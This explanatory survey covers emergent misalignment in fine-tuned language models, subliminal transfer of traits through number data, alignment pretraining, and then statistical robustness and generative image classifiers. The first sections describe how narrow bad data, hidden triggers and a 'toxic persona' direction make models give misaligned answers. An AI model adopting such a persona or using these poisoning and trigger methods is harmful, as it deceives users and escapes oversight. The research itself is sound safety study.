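Evans suggests that weaker models may not understand why the code is harmful, since they would have to notice both the flaw and that the user doesn't know about it. Other datasets affect smaller models more strongly. Quanta Magazine reports rates of around 40% after training on bad medical or financial advice, where the harm is easier to recognise. The null results therefore cast more doubt on insecure code as a universal trigger than on the phenomenon itself.

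### Directions that match a character

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, called activations, and transforms it layer by layer. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues looked for changes in these numbers after fine-tuning in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents each list of activations as a combination of a few directions, many of which match something a person can name. Of 2.1 million directions in GPT-4o, they picked the 1,000 that had strengthened most on the test questions. They then added each one to the original model's activations to see what effect it had.

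Wang and colleagues found ten directions that had the strongest effect on misalignment. They called the most powerful one the "toxic persona" because it was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it made ordinary GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and subtracting it from fine-tuned models suppressed such answers. Several others corresponded to sarcasm or satirical bad advice. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar directions in four open models. Adding a single direction made up to 62% of answers misaligned. They also searched a million web documents for text that activated these directions and found stories about villains and domination.

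Wang and colleagues also trained a reasoning model by reinforcement learning, with a grader that rewarded bad advice. It too became misaligned, even though a reward is a single number and contains far less information than a written example. This suggests that fine-tuning strengthens a character the model already learned in pretraining.

*Position* (2026), a critique of research in this area, reports a result that is harder to interpret. Training on unusual aesthetic preferences led to misaligned answers 5.88% of the time, and training on scatological preferences 4.52% of the time. Another group had measured 4.01% after training on insecure code. Evans replies that a bad character asked to recommend a film would pick a terrible one. That may be right, but if any kind of bad answer counts as evidence of a bad character, the explanation becomes difficult to refute. The experiments that add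 and subtract directions are better evidence, because they change the supposed cause and measure the effect.

### Mixing in good data, and repairing the damage

If fine-tuning strengthens a character, its effect should depend on how much of the data is bad. Wang and colleagues varied the share of bad examples while keeping the dataset at 6,000. Mild misalignment appeared when 75% of the code replies were insecure, while 25% bad data was enough for health advice. The toxic persona direction was already more active at 5% bad data, a share too low to produce any misaligned answers.

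Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations instead of secure code. GPT-4o fine-tuned on this mixture gave misaligned answers to the usual questions less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. When they told it to format its answers as Python strings, the rate rose to 22.3% with 20% insecure code and 25.0% with 90%. Mixing in conversations probably taught the model to treat code as a cue for misbehaving, which secure code can't do because the good examples are then code too. Clean lists of numbers similarly tied German to a user name in the experiments by Clarke and colleagues.

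The cue for misaligned answers can be a topic. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions, but when one question mentioned a fishing trip instead of a boring road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

Fine-tuning on good examples can quickly reduce misalignment. Wang and colleagues took GPT-4o after its training on insecure code and trained it for 35 more steps, with four good examples in each. Secure code reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%, and good health advice reduced them to 0.5%. The model trained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code, so the additional training may have suppressed the broader behaviour without removing its cause. Dubiński and colleagues still found misalignment after training on 10,000 good conversations, with 0.41%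 of answers misaligned when the prompt resembled the code data.

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found that differences in answer length could explain some quick repairs. They trained a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters on risky financial advice and then on safe advice. About 40 safe examples seemed to undo the effects of the risky advice, and training on risky advice again did not bring them back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid repair largely disappeared, and retraining on risky advice brought the effects back. Researchers who compare good and bad data need to match superficial features such as length before they attribute a difference in results to the good or bad behaviour in the data.

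### Numbers that pass on a preference

A dataset can also change a model without containing anything that a person would connect with the change. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Nature* published their paper in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

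1. Instruct a model, the teacher, to love a particular animal.
2. Have it continue lists of three-digit numbers.
3. Discard any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the model, the student, on about 10,000 of the remaining replies, without the instruction.
5. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

When the teacher had a preference for owls, the student trained on its numbers chose owls about 60% of the time. The preference did not transfer from a GPT teacher to a Llama student. Evans thinks this rules out a hidden meaning in the numbers, since models trained on similar text would have learned the same associations. The signal is a pattern that people can't see, like non-robust features in photographs.

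### Why one gradient step is enough

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem about the simplest case, in which teacher and student start with the same parameters θ₀ and each takes one small training step. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) derive a closely related result in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*. The argument requires only the gradient.

Let L be a loss that is low when the model prefers owls. The teacher takes one step to reduce it:

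Δ_T = −α ∇L(θ₀).

The student never uses L. It receives an unrelated input x and learns to match the teacher's output, with half the squared difference as its loss. Let J be the table of derivatives of that output with respect to the parameters. The teacher's output differs from the student's by about JΔ_T, so one gradient step of size β moves the student by

Δ_S = β Jᵀ J Δ_T.

The student's loss on the owl preference therefore changes by about

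∇L(θ₀) · Δ_S = −(β/α) |JΔ_T|².

A squared length can't be negative, so this change can't raise the loss. It lowers the loss unless JΔ_T is zero, which would mean that the teacher's preference had no effect on its output for x.

For example, suppose a model has two parameters, a and b, both starting at 0. Its preference for owls is a + b, and the number it writes is a. In the teacher, both parameters rise to 0.1, so its preference is 0.2 and it writes 0.1. When a student with the same starting parameters learns to copy that number, its a rises to 0.1, which raises its preference to 0.1 as well. In an unrelated model whose preference for owls was b − a, copying the same number would lower the preference.

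The theorem covers one training step, but real training takes many. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tested a longer run with small networks. The teacher learned to classify MNIST digits, using ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. The student had the same design and starting parameters, but learned only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. It then classified 55% of real digits correctly, averaged over 100 seeds, compared with 10% for guessing.

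At each step, Kitkana and Arora compared the student's gradient with the gradient that would have taught it digits. The two gradients were almost at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.0075, but they pointed slightly the same way on 78% of steps. When they removed the part of the student's gradient that pointed in the digit gradient's direction, accuracy fell to 10%, while the student still matched the extra outputs just as well. The student had therefore learned the digits from this small overlap, repeated over the whole run.

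A student model doesn't always pick up a teacher's changed behaviour, even when both start from the same weights. In *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, Zhang and Chen (2026) trained a teacher to confuse trousers with sandals in pictures of clothing, then trained students to match only its answers about digits. A very narrow network picked up about 41% of the teacher's confusion, but two convolutional networks picked up almost none. In the convolutional networks, the teacher's answers about digits contained almost no useful trace of the change.

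### How the signal travels in language models

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that a single direction in the activations accounts for most of the effect. They measured the average shift in the teacher's activations caused by an instruction to love an animal. When they removed this shift while the teacher wrote its numbers, the student acquired almost none of the preference. When they added the shift without the instruction, the student still acquired the preference. The student's activations moved in nearly the same direction during training, and undoing that movement removed more than half of the preference.

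Part of the signal can lie in how often the teacher uses each number. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) replaced each of the teacher's numbers with one drawn at random, preserving only how often the teacher used each number. In small Pythia models, 40% to 92% of the effect survived, compared with only 5% to 36% in OLMo models, another open family.

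Tang and colleagues also tested how much teacher and student need to share. They trained students on numbers from many teachers and counted how often a student's preference for the target animal exceeded that of every control student:

| What the two Pythia models shared | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initial parameters, but not the order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
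| Order of pretraining data, but not initial parameters | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Even the last row is far above chance, so the effect does not strictly require a shared start, though a shared start makes it much stronger.

Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is an artefact of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the model's weights and trains a small addition to them. In their experiments, the effect was strongest when the addition was of intermediate size, vanished when they trained all the weights, and never appeared in Llama 3.1. It also depended on the standing instruction at the start of the conversation. Wolves appeared in 50.4% of one Qwen student's answers under the instruction used in training, but in only 12.9% without it. The figure before training was 8.9%. Tang and colleagues got transfer in a Pythia model while training all its weights,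 so LoRA can't be the whole explanation. But the preference is fragile in most open models, and the 60% for owls is not typical.

### Text about AI in pretraining

If fine-tuning draws on characters from pretraining, changing the pretraining text should change the assistant. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. One used ordinary web text, and another used the same text after a filter had removed most discussion of AI. The other two added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved either badly or well. The researchers then gave each model scenarios with two possible actions and counted how often it chose the misaligned one:

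| Pretraining text | Scenarios covered by the added documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| 1% about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| 1% about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a much larger effect than the bad ones, and they also helped in scenarios that none of the added documents described. After identical post-training, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time when instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model trained on bad examples was worse than the ordinary model at first but ended up better.

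These figures measure which of two answers a model picks, and it may act differently as an agent. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) also reports that, despite the good examples, all four models became misaligned after later narrow fine-tuning on bad data.

### Whether these are small changes

The documents added in *Alignment Pretraining* made up only one per cent of the training data, but they contained about 5.5 billion tokens, some 13,000 times as many as were in the 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used.

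A fine-tuning set can be tiny compared with the pretraining data and still change a model considerably, because fine-tuning comes last and all its steps push in the same direction. If each of the 6,000 code examples had 500 tokens, the whole set would come to 3 million tokens, or 0.0003% of a trillion-token pretraining set, but every example the model saw during fine-tuning was bad. Examples that make up only a small share of the fine-tuning set can also change behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues report that GPT-4.1 took on Hitler's identity after training on 90 harmless-looking personal facts that together match his biography, mixed with about 3,000 ordinary examples. They found this only when a question had the same unusual formatting as the 90 facts.

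A small set of examples can also involve a lot of training, because each example can be used many times. The model went through the 90 facts seven times during training. In one of Tang and colleagues' experiments, where the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, repeating a few hundred texts produced about 90% of the effect of using 20,000 different ones.

Schreiber and Goldstein trained their open models on 5,400 examples in 43 steps, with a batch size of 128. With one seed, DeepSeek-V3.1 had acquired 93% of its skill at writing insecure code by step 8, with no significant misalignment, and became misaligned only afterwards. Stopping at step 8 avoids the misalignment, but the model has then seen only about 1,000 examples, so the effect of fewer steps can't be separated from the effect of fewer examples. Their test on GPT-4o is more informative because they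 kept the data the same and cut the step size to 3% of its usual value. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the coding performance, so much of the misalignment depended on how far training moved the model.

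## Statistical conclusions that depend on a handful of observations

Researchers have to train a language model to find out how a few thousand examples affect it, but a short formula gives the effect of each observation on an average or a straight line fitted to data. These simpler models also have a stated form, so researchers can examine whether that form is correct and whether small changes to the data have little effect on a model with the correct form.

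### One wrong number in a hundred

The mean of the whole numbers from 1 to 100 is 50.5, and so is the median, the midpoint of the sorted list. If a clerk types the 100 as 10,000, the mean rises to 149.5, which is higher than all 99 correct numbers. The median stays at 50.5 because the largest number is still the largest. If the clerk instead types the 1 as 10,000, the median rises to 51.5, the most that any error in that one number could raise it.

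The breakdown point of an estimator is the smallest share of the data that, if corrupted, can push the estimate beyond any limit. The mean of 100 numbers has a breakdown point of 1%, because corrupting one number is enough, and this share falls towards zero as the dataset grows. The median has a breakdown point of 50%. Even if 49 of the 100 numbers are replaced with very large ones, the two middle values are still genuine.

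Least squares, the usual way to fit a line, minimises the sum of the squared vertical errors, so a single bad point can tilt the line by any amount. Repeated median regression resists this. It finds the median slope of the lines joining each point to all the others, then uses the median of those medians as the slope of the fitted line. Its breakdown point is 50%, meaning that about half the points must be corrupted before the estimate can become arbitrarily wrong.

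The statistician Frank Hampel introduced a measure for small doses of bad data, the influence function. Let T be the estimator and F the distribution of the data. Mix in a small share ε of observations that all have the value d, and divide the change in the estimate by ε:

IF(d) = lim (ε → 0) of [ T((1 − ε)F + ε·δ_d) − T(F) ] / ε,

where δ_d is the distribution that always gives d. For the mean this is d minus the mean, which has no limit. For the median it is never more than 1/(2f) in size, where f is the density of the data at the median. The numbers from 1 to 100 have a density of about 0.01, so the limit is 50, and a 1% dose of the worst possible data moves the median by about 0.5. (Turning the 1 into 10,000 moved it by 1 because that takes a number away from below and adds one above.) The formula Koh and Liang used to choose a training image to alter is the same derivative for a trained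 classifier.

### Removing households from a trial

Studies lose data when people move away or refuse to answer, and the places where a policy is later applied differ a little from the places studied. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020) asked in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* whether removing a small share of the observations could overturn a study's conclusion.

Trying every subset is hopeless. There are over a billion ways to remove 4 observations from 400, which would take 33 years at one second each. They approximate the worst subset as follows:

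1. Run the original analysis once.
2. For each observation, compute an influence score, the rate at which the result changes as that observation's weight goes down.
3. Rank the observations by score and add up the largest scores in the chosen direction, until the sum is big enough to overturn the conclusion.
4. Remove those observations and run the analysis again.

The last step matters most because any reversal of the conclusion in the new analysis is a fact about the data, even if the method that picked the observations was rough.

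The best-known case is a trial in Mexico that gave randomly chosen communities greater access to microcredit (very small loans). Across 16,561 households, the estimated effect of access on business profit was −4.55 dollars per fortnight, adjusted for purchasing power, with a standard error of 5.88. When Broderick and colleagues removed one household, which had an influence score of 4.95, the estimate became +0.40 and the standard error fell to 3.19. If the groups with and without access were roughly equal in size, this household's profit must have differed from its group's average by about 41,000 dollars a fortnight.

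The change of sign does not contradict the original study, which found no statistically significant effect. At the usual 5% level, an effect is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. But removing 14 chosen households gave a significant loss of 10.96 dollars, and removing 15 chosen households gave a significant gain of 7.03 dollars.

The table gives some of their other results. Oregon used a lottery to offer places in Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. The cash transfers went to poor households in Mexican villages, and the researchers also measured spending by the other households there.

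| Result | Estimate (standard error) | Removed to change the sign | Removed to gain or lose significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microcredit and profit, Mexico | −4.55 (5.88) | 1 (0.01%) | 14 (0.08%) |
| Microcredit and profit, Philippines | 66.56 (78.13) | 9 (0.81%) | 4 (0.36%) |
| Medicaid and not being in poor health | 0.099 (0.018) | 155 (0.66%) | 100 (0.43%) |
| Medicaid and days without impairment | 1.317 (0.563) | 73 (0.33%) | 10 (0.05%) |
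| Cash transfers, poor households | 33.86 (4.47) | 697 (6.63%) | 435 (4.14%) |
| Cash transfers, other households | 21.49 (9.41) | 30 (0.70%) | 3 (0.07%) |

The estimate for poor health is 5.5 standard errors from zero, yet removing 219 people, 0.94% of the sample, turns it into a significant effect in the other direction. In the last row, the result for households that were not poor was the fragile one, even though the original researchers had already discarded the highest spenders among them.

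### Why the standard error doesn't reveal this

A standard error measures how much an estimate would vary between random samples from the same population. Removing the most influential observations is not random, so its effect follows a different formula. With N observations,

standard error = σ/√N,

largest change from removing a share α ≈ σ × T.

Here σ measures the spread of the influence scores. The factor T depends on α and on the shape of that spread, and is never more than √(α(1 − α)). For α = 1%, this maximum is about 0.1, and T is 0.027 if the scores are normally distributed. N appears only in the first formula.

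Suppose someone draws a million numbers from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 1. The standard error is 0.001, so the sample mean will be about 20 standard errors above zero, which is very strong evidence that the true mean is positive. Yet removing the highest 1% of the numbers lowers the sample mean by about 0.027, to roughly −0.007. This happens even though the model is correct, the data are genuine, and there are no more outliers than a normal distribution produces. The sign changes because the effect is small compared with the spread of the data, so collecting a hundred million numbers would not prevent it.

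Some failures are therefore almost automatic. An estimate near zero needs to move by only 1.96 standard errors to become significant, and this distance shrinks as N grows. With normally distributed scores and more than about 5,400 observations, removing the right 1% can make any null result significant. So failing at 1% means little for a large study with a null result. The Mexican trial is more striking because, by the same arithmetic, producing a significant gain should have required removing over 100 households, but removing 15 was enough.

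Konrad and Kuschnig (2025), in *Testing Most Influential Sets*, turned this kind of comparison into a formal test. They set the most influential observations aside, split the rest of the sample into blocks and find the largest influence in each block. They then fit an extreme value distribution to these maxima and calculate how often chance alone would produce an influence as large as the one observed. When the data have heavy tails, as incomes do, and the set has a fixed size, the maxima follow a Fréchet distribution. With light tails, or a set that grows slowly with the sample, they follow a Gumbel distribution. Very large values are much rarer under a Gumbel distribution, so an influence that would be alarming in data on heights could be ordinary in data on profits.

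If a result fails their test, Broderick and colleagues recommend more caution in applying it to other populations, which seems right. They do not suggest discarding the result.

### Where adding up the effects goes wrong

Influence scores describe tiny changes in weight, and removing an observation is not a tiny change. For a line through the origin with slope b, the exact effect of removing a set of points is

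b − b_new = (sum of x·r over the removed points) / (sum of x² over the remaining points),

where r is a point's vertical distance from the original line. The approximation has the same numerator but divides by the sum of x² over all the points. The difference is harmless unless the removed points supply much of that sum.

Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, fitted a line to 1,000 points scattered around a slope of −1, plus one point at x = y = 1,000,000. That distant point changes the fitted slope to almost +1. Because the line passes so close to it, its residual is nearly zero, and its influence score understates its effect about a billionfold. The approximation, which relies on these scores, removed an ordinary point instead and missed that dropping the distant point would make the slope negative again.

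Points can also hide one another's influence, which statisticians call masking. In another example, a line fitted to 1,010 points had a slope of 0.52, but without a distant clump of ten points the slope was −0.99. Removing any one of the ten changes little, because the other nine still hold the line in place. The approximation selected a mixture of clump points and ordinary ones, and removing them didn't change the slope's sign.

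The approximation also misses influential observations in real data. In measurements of two genes in mouse brain cells, removing 172 of 65,539 points changed the slope from 0.536 to −0.003, but the approximation did not find a set that reversed the sign even with 656 removals. In a sample of 340 houses from Ames, Iowa, three houses determined whether a larger swimming pool appeared to raise or lower the price, and the approximation missed those three as well.

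A greedy search passed all of these tests. It removes the single most influential point, refits the line, and repeats. With 75,000 observations and 50 variables this took about 75 seconds, against 0.03 for the approximation. Greedy search can still fail if the point that matters most by itself is not in the best set. Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, give an example with only five points, along with a method that always finds the best set of k points for a single coefficient:

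1. Start with a guess η for the largest possible change, such as zero.
2. Score each point by x·r + η·x², and pick the k highest.
3. Compute the exact change from removing those k points, and make it the new η.
4. Repeat until the chosen set stays the same.

The first term gives more weight to points that pull on the line, and the second to points that hold it in place. If the regression includes other variables, the method adjusts for them beforehand and keeps the adjustment fixed, so its answer is exact only for that simplified problem.

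All these errors can only overstate how many observations must be removed to reverse a conclusion. The reversals that Broderick and colleagues confirmed by rerunning the analysis stand, but the numbers in their table are upper limits, and a better search might find smaller sets. Showing that a conclusion is safe requires a proof that no small set can reverse it. In *Provably Auditing Ordinary Least Squares in Low Dimensions*, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022) gave algorithms that can provide this proof when there are few variables. For some regressions on Boston house prices, they certified that the coefficient's sign would stay the same even if more than half the data were removed.

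### Two nearly identical models with opposite conclusions

So far the model has stayed fixed while the data changed. In a Bayesian analysis, we can also keep the data fixed and change the model. The analysis starts with a prior, which gives each candidate explanation a probability before anyone sees the data. It multiplies each prior probability by the probability of the data under that explanation, then rescales the results to add up to one, which gives the posterior. Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013) asked in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* how far the posterior can move if the model is very slightly wrong.

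They measure closeness mainly by total variation, the largest difference between two distributions in the probability of any one event. At a distance of 0.001, the probability of any event differs by at most 0.1 percentage points. They also use the Prokhorov distance, under which two distributions are also close if slightly shifting the outcomes of one produces the other.

Their theorem covers most models of continuous quantities. For any quantity being estimated and any distance from the original model, however small, sufficiently precise data will lead some models within that distance to posterior estimates as low as the original prior allowed, and others to estimates as high. This is true for any number of observations.

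One of their examples estimates the mean of an unknown distribution between 0 and 1 from a single observation. Model A has one parameter θ, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Outcomes cluster near 0 when θ is near 0, and near 1 when θ is near 1. The observation is 0.5, so by symmetry the posterior estimate of the mean is also 0.5.

Model B is the same as model A except in a narrow gap around 0.5, where it divides the density by a billion unless θ is at least 0.999. If the gap is 0.001 wide, no event's probability changes by as much as a tenth of a percentage point. But the observation fell in the gap, which is extremely unlikely under model B unless θ is at least 0.999. The posterior probability of such a θ is about one in a million under model A and more than 99.9% under model B, so the estimated mean jumps from 0.5 to nearly 1. A third model that made the exception for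 values of θ near 0 instead would move the estimate to nearly 0.

### What the result depends on

Nobody would write down model B before seeing the data. Owhadi and colleagues reply that a worst-case analysis always lets the worst case depend on the data. That is fair, since adversarial attacks on a classifier are also computed for a particular image. But this dependence limits what we can conclude from the theorem about an analyst whose model is slightly wrong by accident. Owhadi and colleagues acknowledge that such bounds are not the only measure of robustness.

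A second reply is to use a stricter distance that limits the ratio of the two densities, which would exclude model B. Total variation depends on differences between probabilities, so lowering a tiny probability a billionfold barely changes it. But Bayes' rule depends on ratios, so the same change is enough to determine the conclusion.

That helps less than one might hope when there are many observations, because the ratios multiply. Owhadi and colleagues worked out a case in which the prior probability of some event can be at most 50%. If every model must give each of n observations a probability within a factor γ of a reference value, the posterior probability can still reach

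1 / (1 + γ^(−2n)).

With γ = 1.01, an error of about 1% per observation, the limit is 88% after 100 observations and above 99.99% after 500. The problem disappears only when γ = 1, but then every model gives the data the same probability, so nothing can be learned from them. They conclude that there is a trade-off between learning and robustness.

The reply about precision is stronger. Bayesian inference is robust when there are only finitely many possible outcomes, because no gap can be cut around an outcome such as "heads". Suppose a bag holds 101 fair coins and one that always lands heads, and a coin drawn at random lands heads ten times in a row. The probability that it is the one that always lands heads is 91%, and miscounting the coins in the bag by two barely changes this.

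With continuous data, the precision required can be fantastic. Owhadi and Scovel (2013), in *Brittleness of Bayesian inference and new Selberg formulas*, considered a prior that specifies only the first k moments of a distribution between 0 and 1 (the averages of x, x² and so on up to xᵏ). After one observation with an error of at most δ, the highest possible posterior estimate of the mean is at least

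1 − 4e·(2kδ/e)^(1/(2k+1)).

To guarantee an estimate of 0.9 where the prior gave 0.5, the formula requires δ to be about one in a million when k = 1 and about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ when k = 10. No instrument will ever reach the second level of precision. The formula gives only a lower limit, so the problem could begin at coarser precision, but the formula doesn't show that ordinary measurements are at risk.

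### Using the data less exactly

If too much precision causes the problem, an analyst can condition on a less precise statement of the data. Models A and B give nearly the same probability to "an observation between 0.45 and 0.55", so conditioning on that statement gives nearly the same answer under both. Miller and Dunson (2015) generalized this approach in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*. Their coarsened posterior conditions on the data being close to what the model would generate, instead of on the exact data.

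If relative entropy, the average logarithm of the density ratio, measures closeness, a simple approximation is to raise the probability of the data to a power between 0 and 1 and otherwise apply Bayes' rule as usual. A standard power is a/(a + n), where n is the number of observations and a reflects how much the analyst trusts the model. The data then count as n·a/(a + n) observations, which is always fewer than a.

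Suppose a coin lands heads 5,100 times in 10,000 flips. The ordinary posterior for its chance of heads centres on 51% with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, which is fairly good evidence of bias. With a = 100, the flips count as only 99, the standard deviation grows to five percentage points, and the evidence of bias disappears. This adjustment is sensible if the flips might not be quite independent, but it throws away useful information if they are independent.

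The power also keeps small errors from multiplying indefinitely. In the example with errors of 1% per observation, the limit stays below 88% no matter how much data arrives. But the approximation would hardly change model B's gap, because the power is close to 1 when there is only one observation. The analyst also has to choose the value of *a*, just as adversarial training requires choosing the size of the perturbation set.

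### The right form and the robust estimator

Choosing the correct form for a model helps when there is plenty of data and the question concerns values outside their range. Owhadi and colleagues describe an analyst who fits a normal distribution to data that are not normal. The fitted mean and standard deviation become accurate as the data accumulate, but the estimated chance of a value six standard deviations from the mean can be too low by a factor of 14 million. More data would shrink that error only if the analyst used a distribution of the right form.

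Even if the correct numbers are normally distributed, which makes the mean the best estimator, one mistyped entry can move the mean by any amount. An estimator with bounded influence, such as the median, limits the effect of the error. However, for normal data the median needs about 57% more observations to be as precise as the mean.

A robust estimator only partly protects a conclusion against the removal of genuine observations. In the sample of a million numbers with a mean of 0.02, removing the top 0.7% is enough to make the mean negative, while the median stays positive until about 1.6% are removed. Because the effect is small relative to the spread, a researcher would need less noisy measurements or a different question to reach a conclusion that survives the loss of 5% of the data.

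Switching to the median also changes what is being measured. The mean profit in a microcredit trial depends on the few households that gain or lose a great deal, but those households may not affect the median at all. If they are the reason for offering the loans, or for worrying about them, the median is a poor substitute for the mean, even though it is more stable.

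## Classifiers that model how each kind of image arises

An ordinary image classifier learns p(y|x), the probability of each label y given an image x. A boundary between the classes is enough for this, so the classifier need not learn what pictures of cats are like in general. A generative classifier learns p(x|y), which is how likely the image x is among pictures of class y, and then applies Bayes' rule:

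p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / Σ_c p(x|c) p(c).

Suppose cats and dogs are the only classes and are equally common. If an image is 50 times as likely among pictures of cats as among pictures of dogs, the rule gives "cat" a probability of 50/51, or about 98%.

### Why such a model might be robust

*Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) describes a hypothetical model that has learned that cats have four legs and two pointed ears, and checks whether an image could have come from those features. Changing each pixel's intensity by a few levels does not remove an ear, so it should only slightly change p(x|cat), the likelihood of the image under the cat class. An image unlike anything in the training data should be unlikely under every class, whereas an ordinary classifier may label it with high confidence.

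The argument assumes that the true p(x|y) changes gradually over short distances, but it may not. In the Gaussian problem that Ilyas and colleagues analysed, the best classifier uses the exact distribution of each class, yet a small change along one coordinate with very low variance still reverses its prediction. If photographs contain patterns like this, an accurate model will learn them too.

### One model for each digit

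Schott and colleagues trained ten variational autoencoders, one for each digit in MNIST. The part of an autoencoder that matters here is the decoder G, which turns a short list of numbers z into a drawing of its digit. To classify an image x, their system works as follows:

1. For each digit c, try 8,000 random values of z and keep the one whose drawing fits x best.
2. Improve that z with 50 steps of gradient descent.
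3. Score the digit by −|G_c(z) − x|²/(2σ²), minus a penalty if z is unusual, where σ is a constant.
4. Choose the digit with the highest score.

An autoencoder normally also has an encoder, a network that estimates z from the image in one step. The researchers used the encoder only in training, because an adversarial image could make its estimate wrong.

The search over drawings gives a lower limit on the size of the change an attacker needs. Suppose the closest drawing of the correct digit is a distance d_y from the image, and the closest drawing of any other digit is d_c away. A change of length ε adds at most ε to d_y and takes at most ε from d_c. If we ignore the penalty on z, the label can't change until ε reaches (d_c − d_y)/2. For example, if the distances are 3 and 5, no change shorter than 1 can alter the label. The full bound averaged 0.69 over the test digits, compared with 0.48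 for an earlier method. The bound assumes the search finds the closest drawing of each wrong digit, which is plausible because z is short and the drawings change smoothly with it.

Schott and colleagues then attacked three classifiers: this system, a version of it that first rounds every pixel to black or white, and the network that Mądry and colleagues had trained. They ran many attacks on each image and counted the best result. The ℓ0 norm in the last row is the number of changed pixels.

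| Accuracy on MNIST | Ordinary network | Mądry's network | One model per digit | One model per digit, with rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 99.1% | 98.8% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| ℓ2 limit of 1.5 | 8% | 35% | 80% | 39% |
| ℓ∞ limit of 0.3 | 0% | 88% | 8% | 77% |
| ℓ0 limit of 12 | 19% | 0% | 78% | 82% |

Mądry's network is the most robust only in the norm it was trained for, and even there the version with rounding would have been much more robust at a limit of 0.35 instead of 0.3. When the attacker may change 12 pixels by any amount, adversarial training makes the network less robust than ordinary training does. Mądry and colleagues had reported that it took a median ℓ2 change of more than 5 to change the network's answers. The Boundary Attack, which uses only the network's answers and no gradients, needed a median change of only 1.4.

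The good ℓ∞ result comes more from rounding than from the models of digits. Without rounding, the generative classifier kept only 8% accuracy, while an ordinary network with rounding kept 64%. The ℓ2 and ℓ0 results are better evidence for the generative approach, because the ordinary network with rounding kept only 3% accuracy under ℓ2 attacks and 38% under ℓ0 attacks.

The generative classifier's errors also made more sense to people, because the smallest changes that fooled it often produced something halfway between two digits. Starting from random noise, Schott and colleagues made unrecognisable images that the ordinary network and Mądry's network labelled "1" with more than 90% confidence, but they could not do this to the generative classifier. They acknowledged that the generative classifier's search blocks the gradients most attacks need. They designed an attack for it that moves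 the image towards the best drawing of a wrong digit, and warned that better attacks might exist.

In a preliminary test on CIFAR-10, the method classified only 54% of unaltered images correctly.

### Why photographs are harder

*Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2019) used flow models to look for the reason. These are invertible networks that can compute p(x|y), the probability of an image given its class, exactly. The paper's CIFAR-10 model needed about 3.5 bits per pixel value, or about 10,800 bits per image. Knowing which of the ten classes an image belongs to saves at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3, of those bits, so a model that ignores the class does almost as well on the training objective. The model's classification accuracy was 56.8%, and it rose to 84% when a separate reward for correct labels was added to the objective.

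The same arithmetic undermines the argument for robustness, because a change that is a negligible fraction of the log-likelihood can still decide the label. A tenth of a per cent of 10,800 bits is 10.8 bits. If a perturbation changes the log-likelihood by that much under one class but not under another, it shifts the odds between them by a factor of about 1,800.

Fetaya and colleagues also had the model reject any image whose likelihood fell below a threshold. The Boundary Attack, adapted to avoid rejection, never succeeded on MNIST within an ℓ2 distance of 1.5. On CIFAR-10 it always succeeded within 0.13, about a quarter of the usual limit, even though the threshold rejected a fifth of the real test images.

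The researchers found a likely cause of the failure by blending images. When they mixed two digits from different classes, the likelihood fell sharply between them, as it should. But mixtures of two CIFAR-10 photographs were on average slightly more likely than the photographs themselves, so an attacker could move from one class to another without a drop in likelihood. To test whether the difficulty lay in recognising the classes, the researchers put MNIST digits on CIFAR-10 backgrounds. The model still classified 98% of the digits correctly, but mixtures of these images were again as likely as real ones. The problem seems to come from variation in photographs that is unrelated to their class.

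Fetaya and colleagues proved with a constructed example that better modelling can't remove the problem in general. In a version with specific numbers, the data has 3,072 dimensions, and class A lies almost entirely in a shell between radius 1 and radius 1.01, with one millionth of it inside radius 1. Class B lies far away, except for one billionth of it inside radius 1. The model matches class B exactly but assumes class A is spread evenly over the whole ball of radius 1.01.

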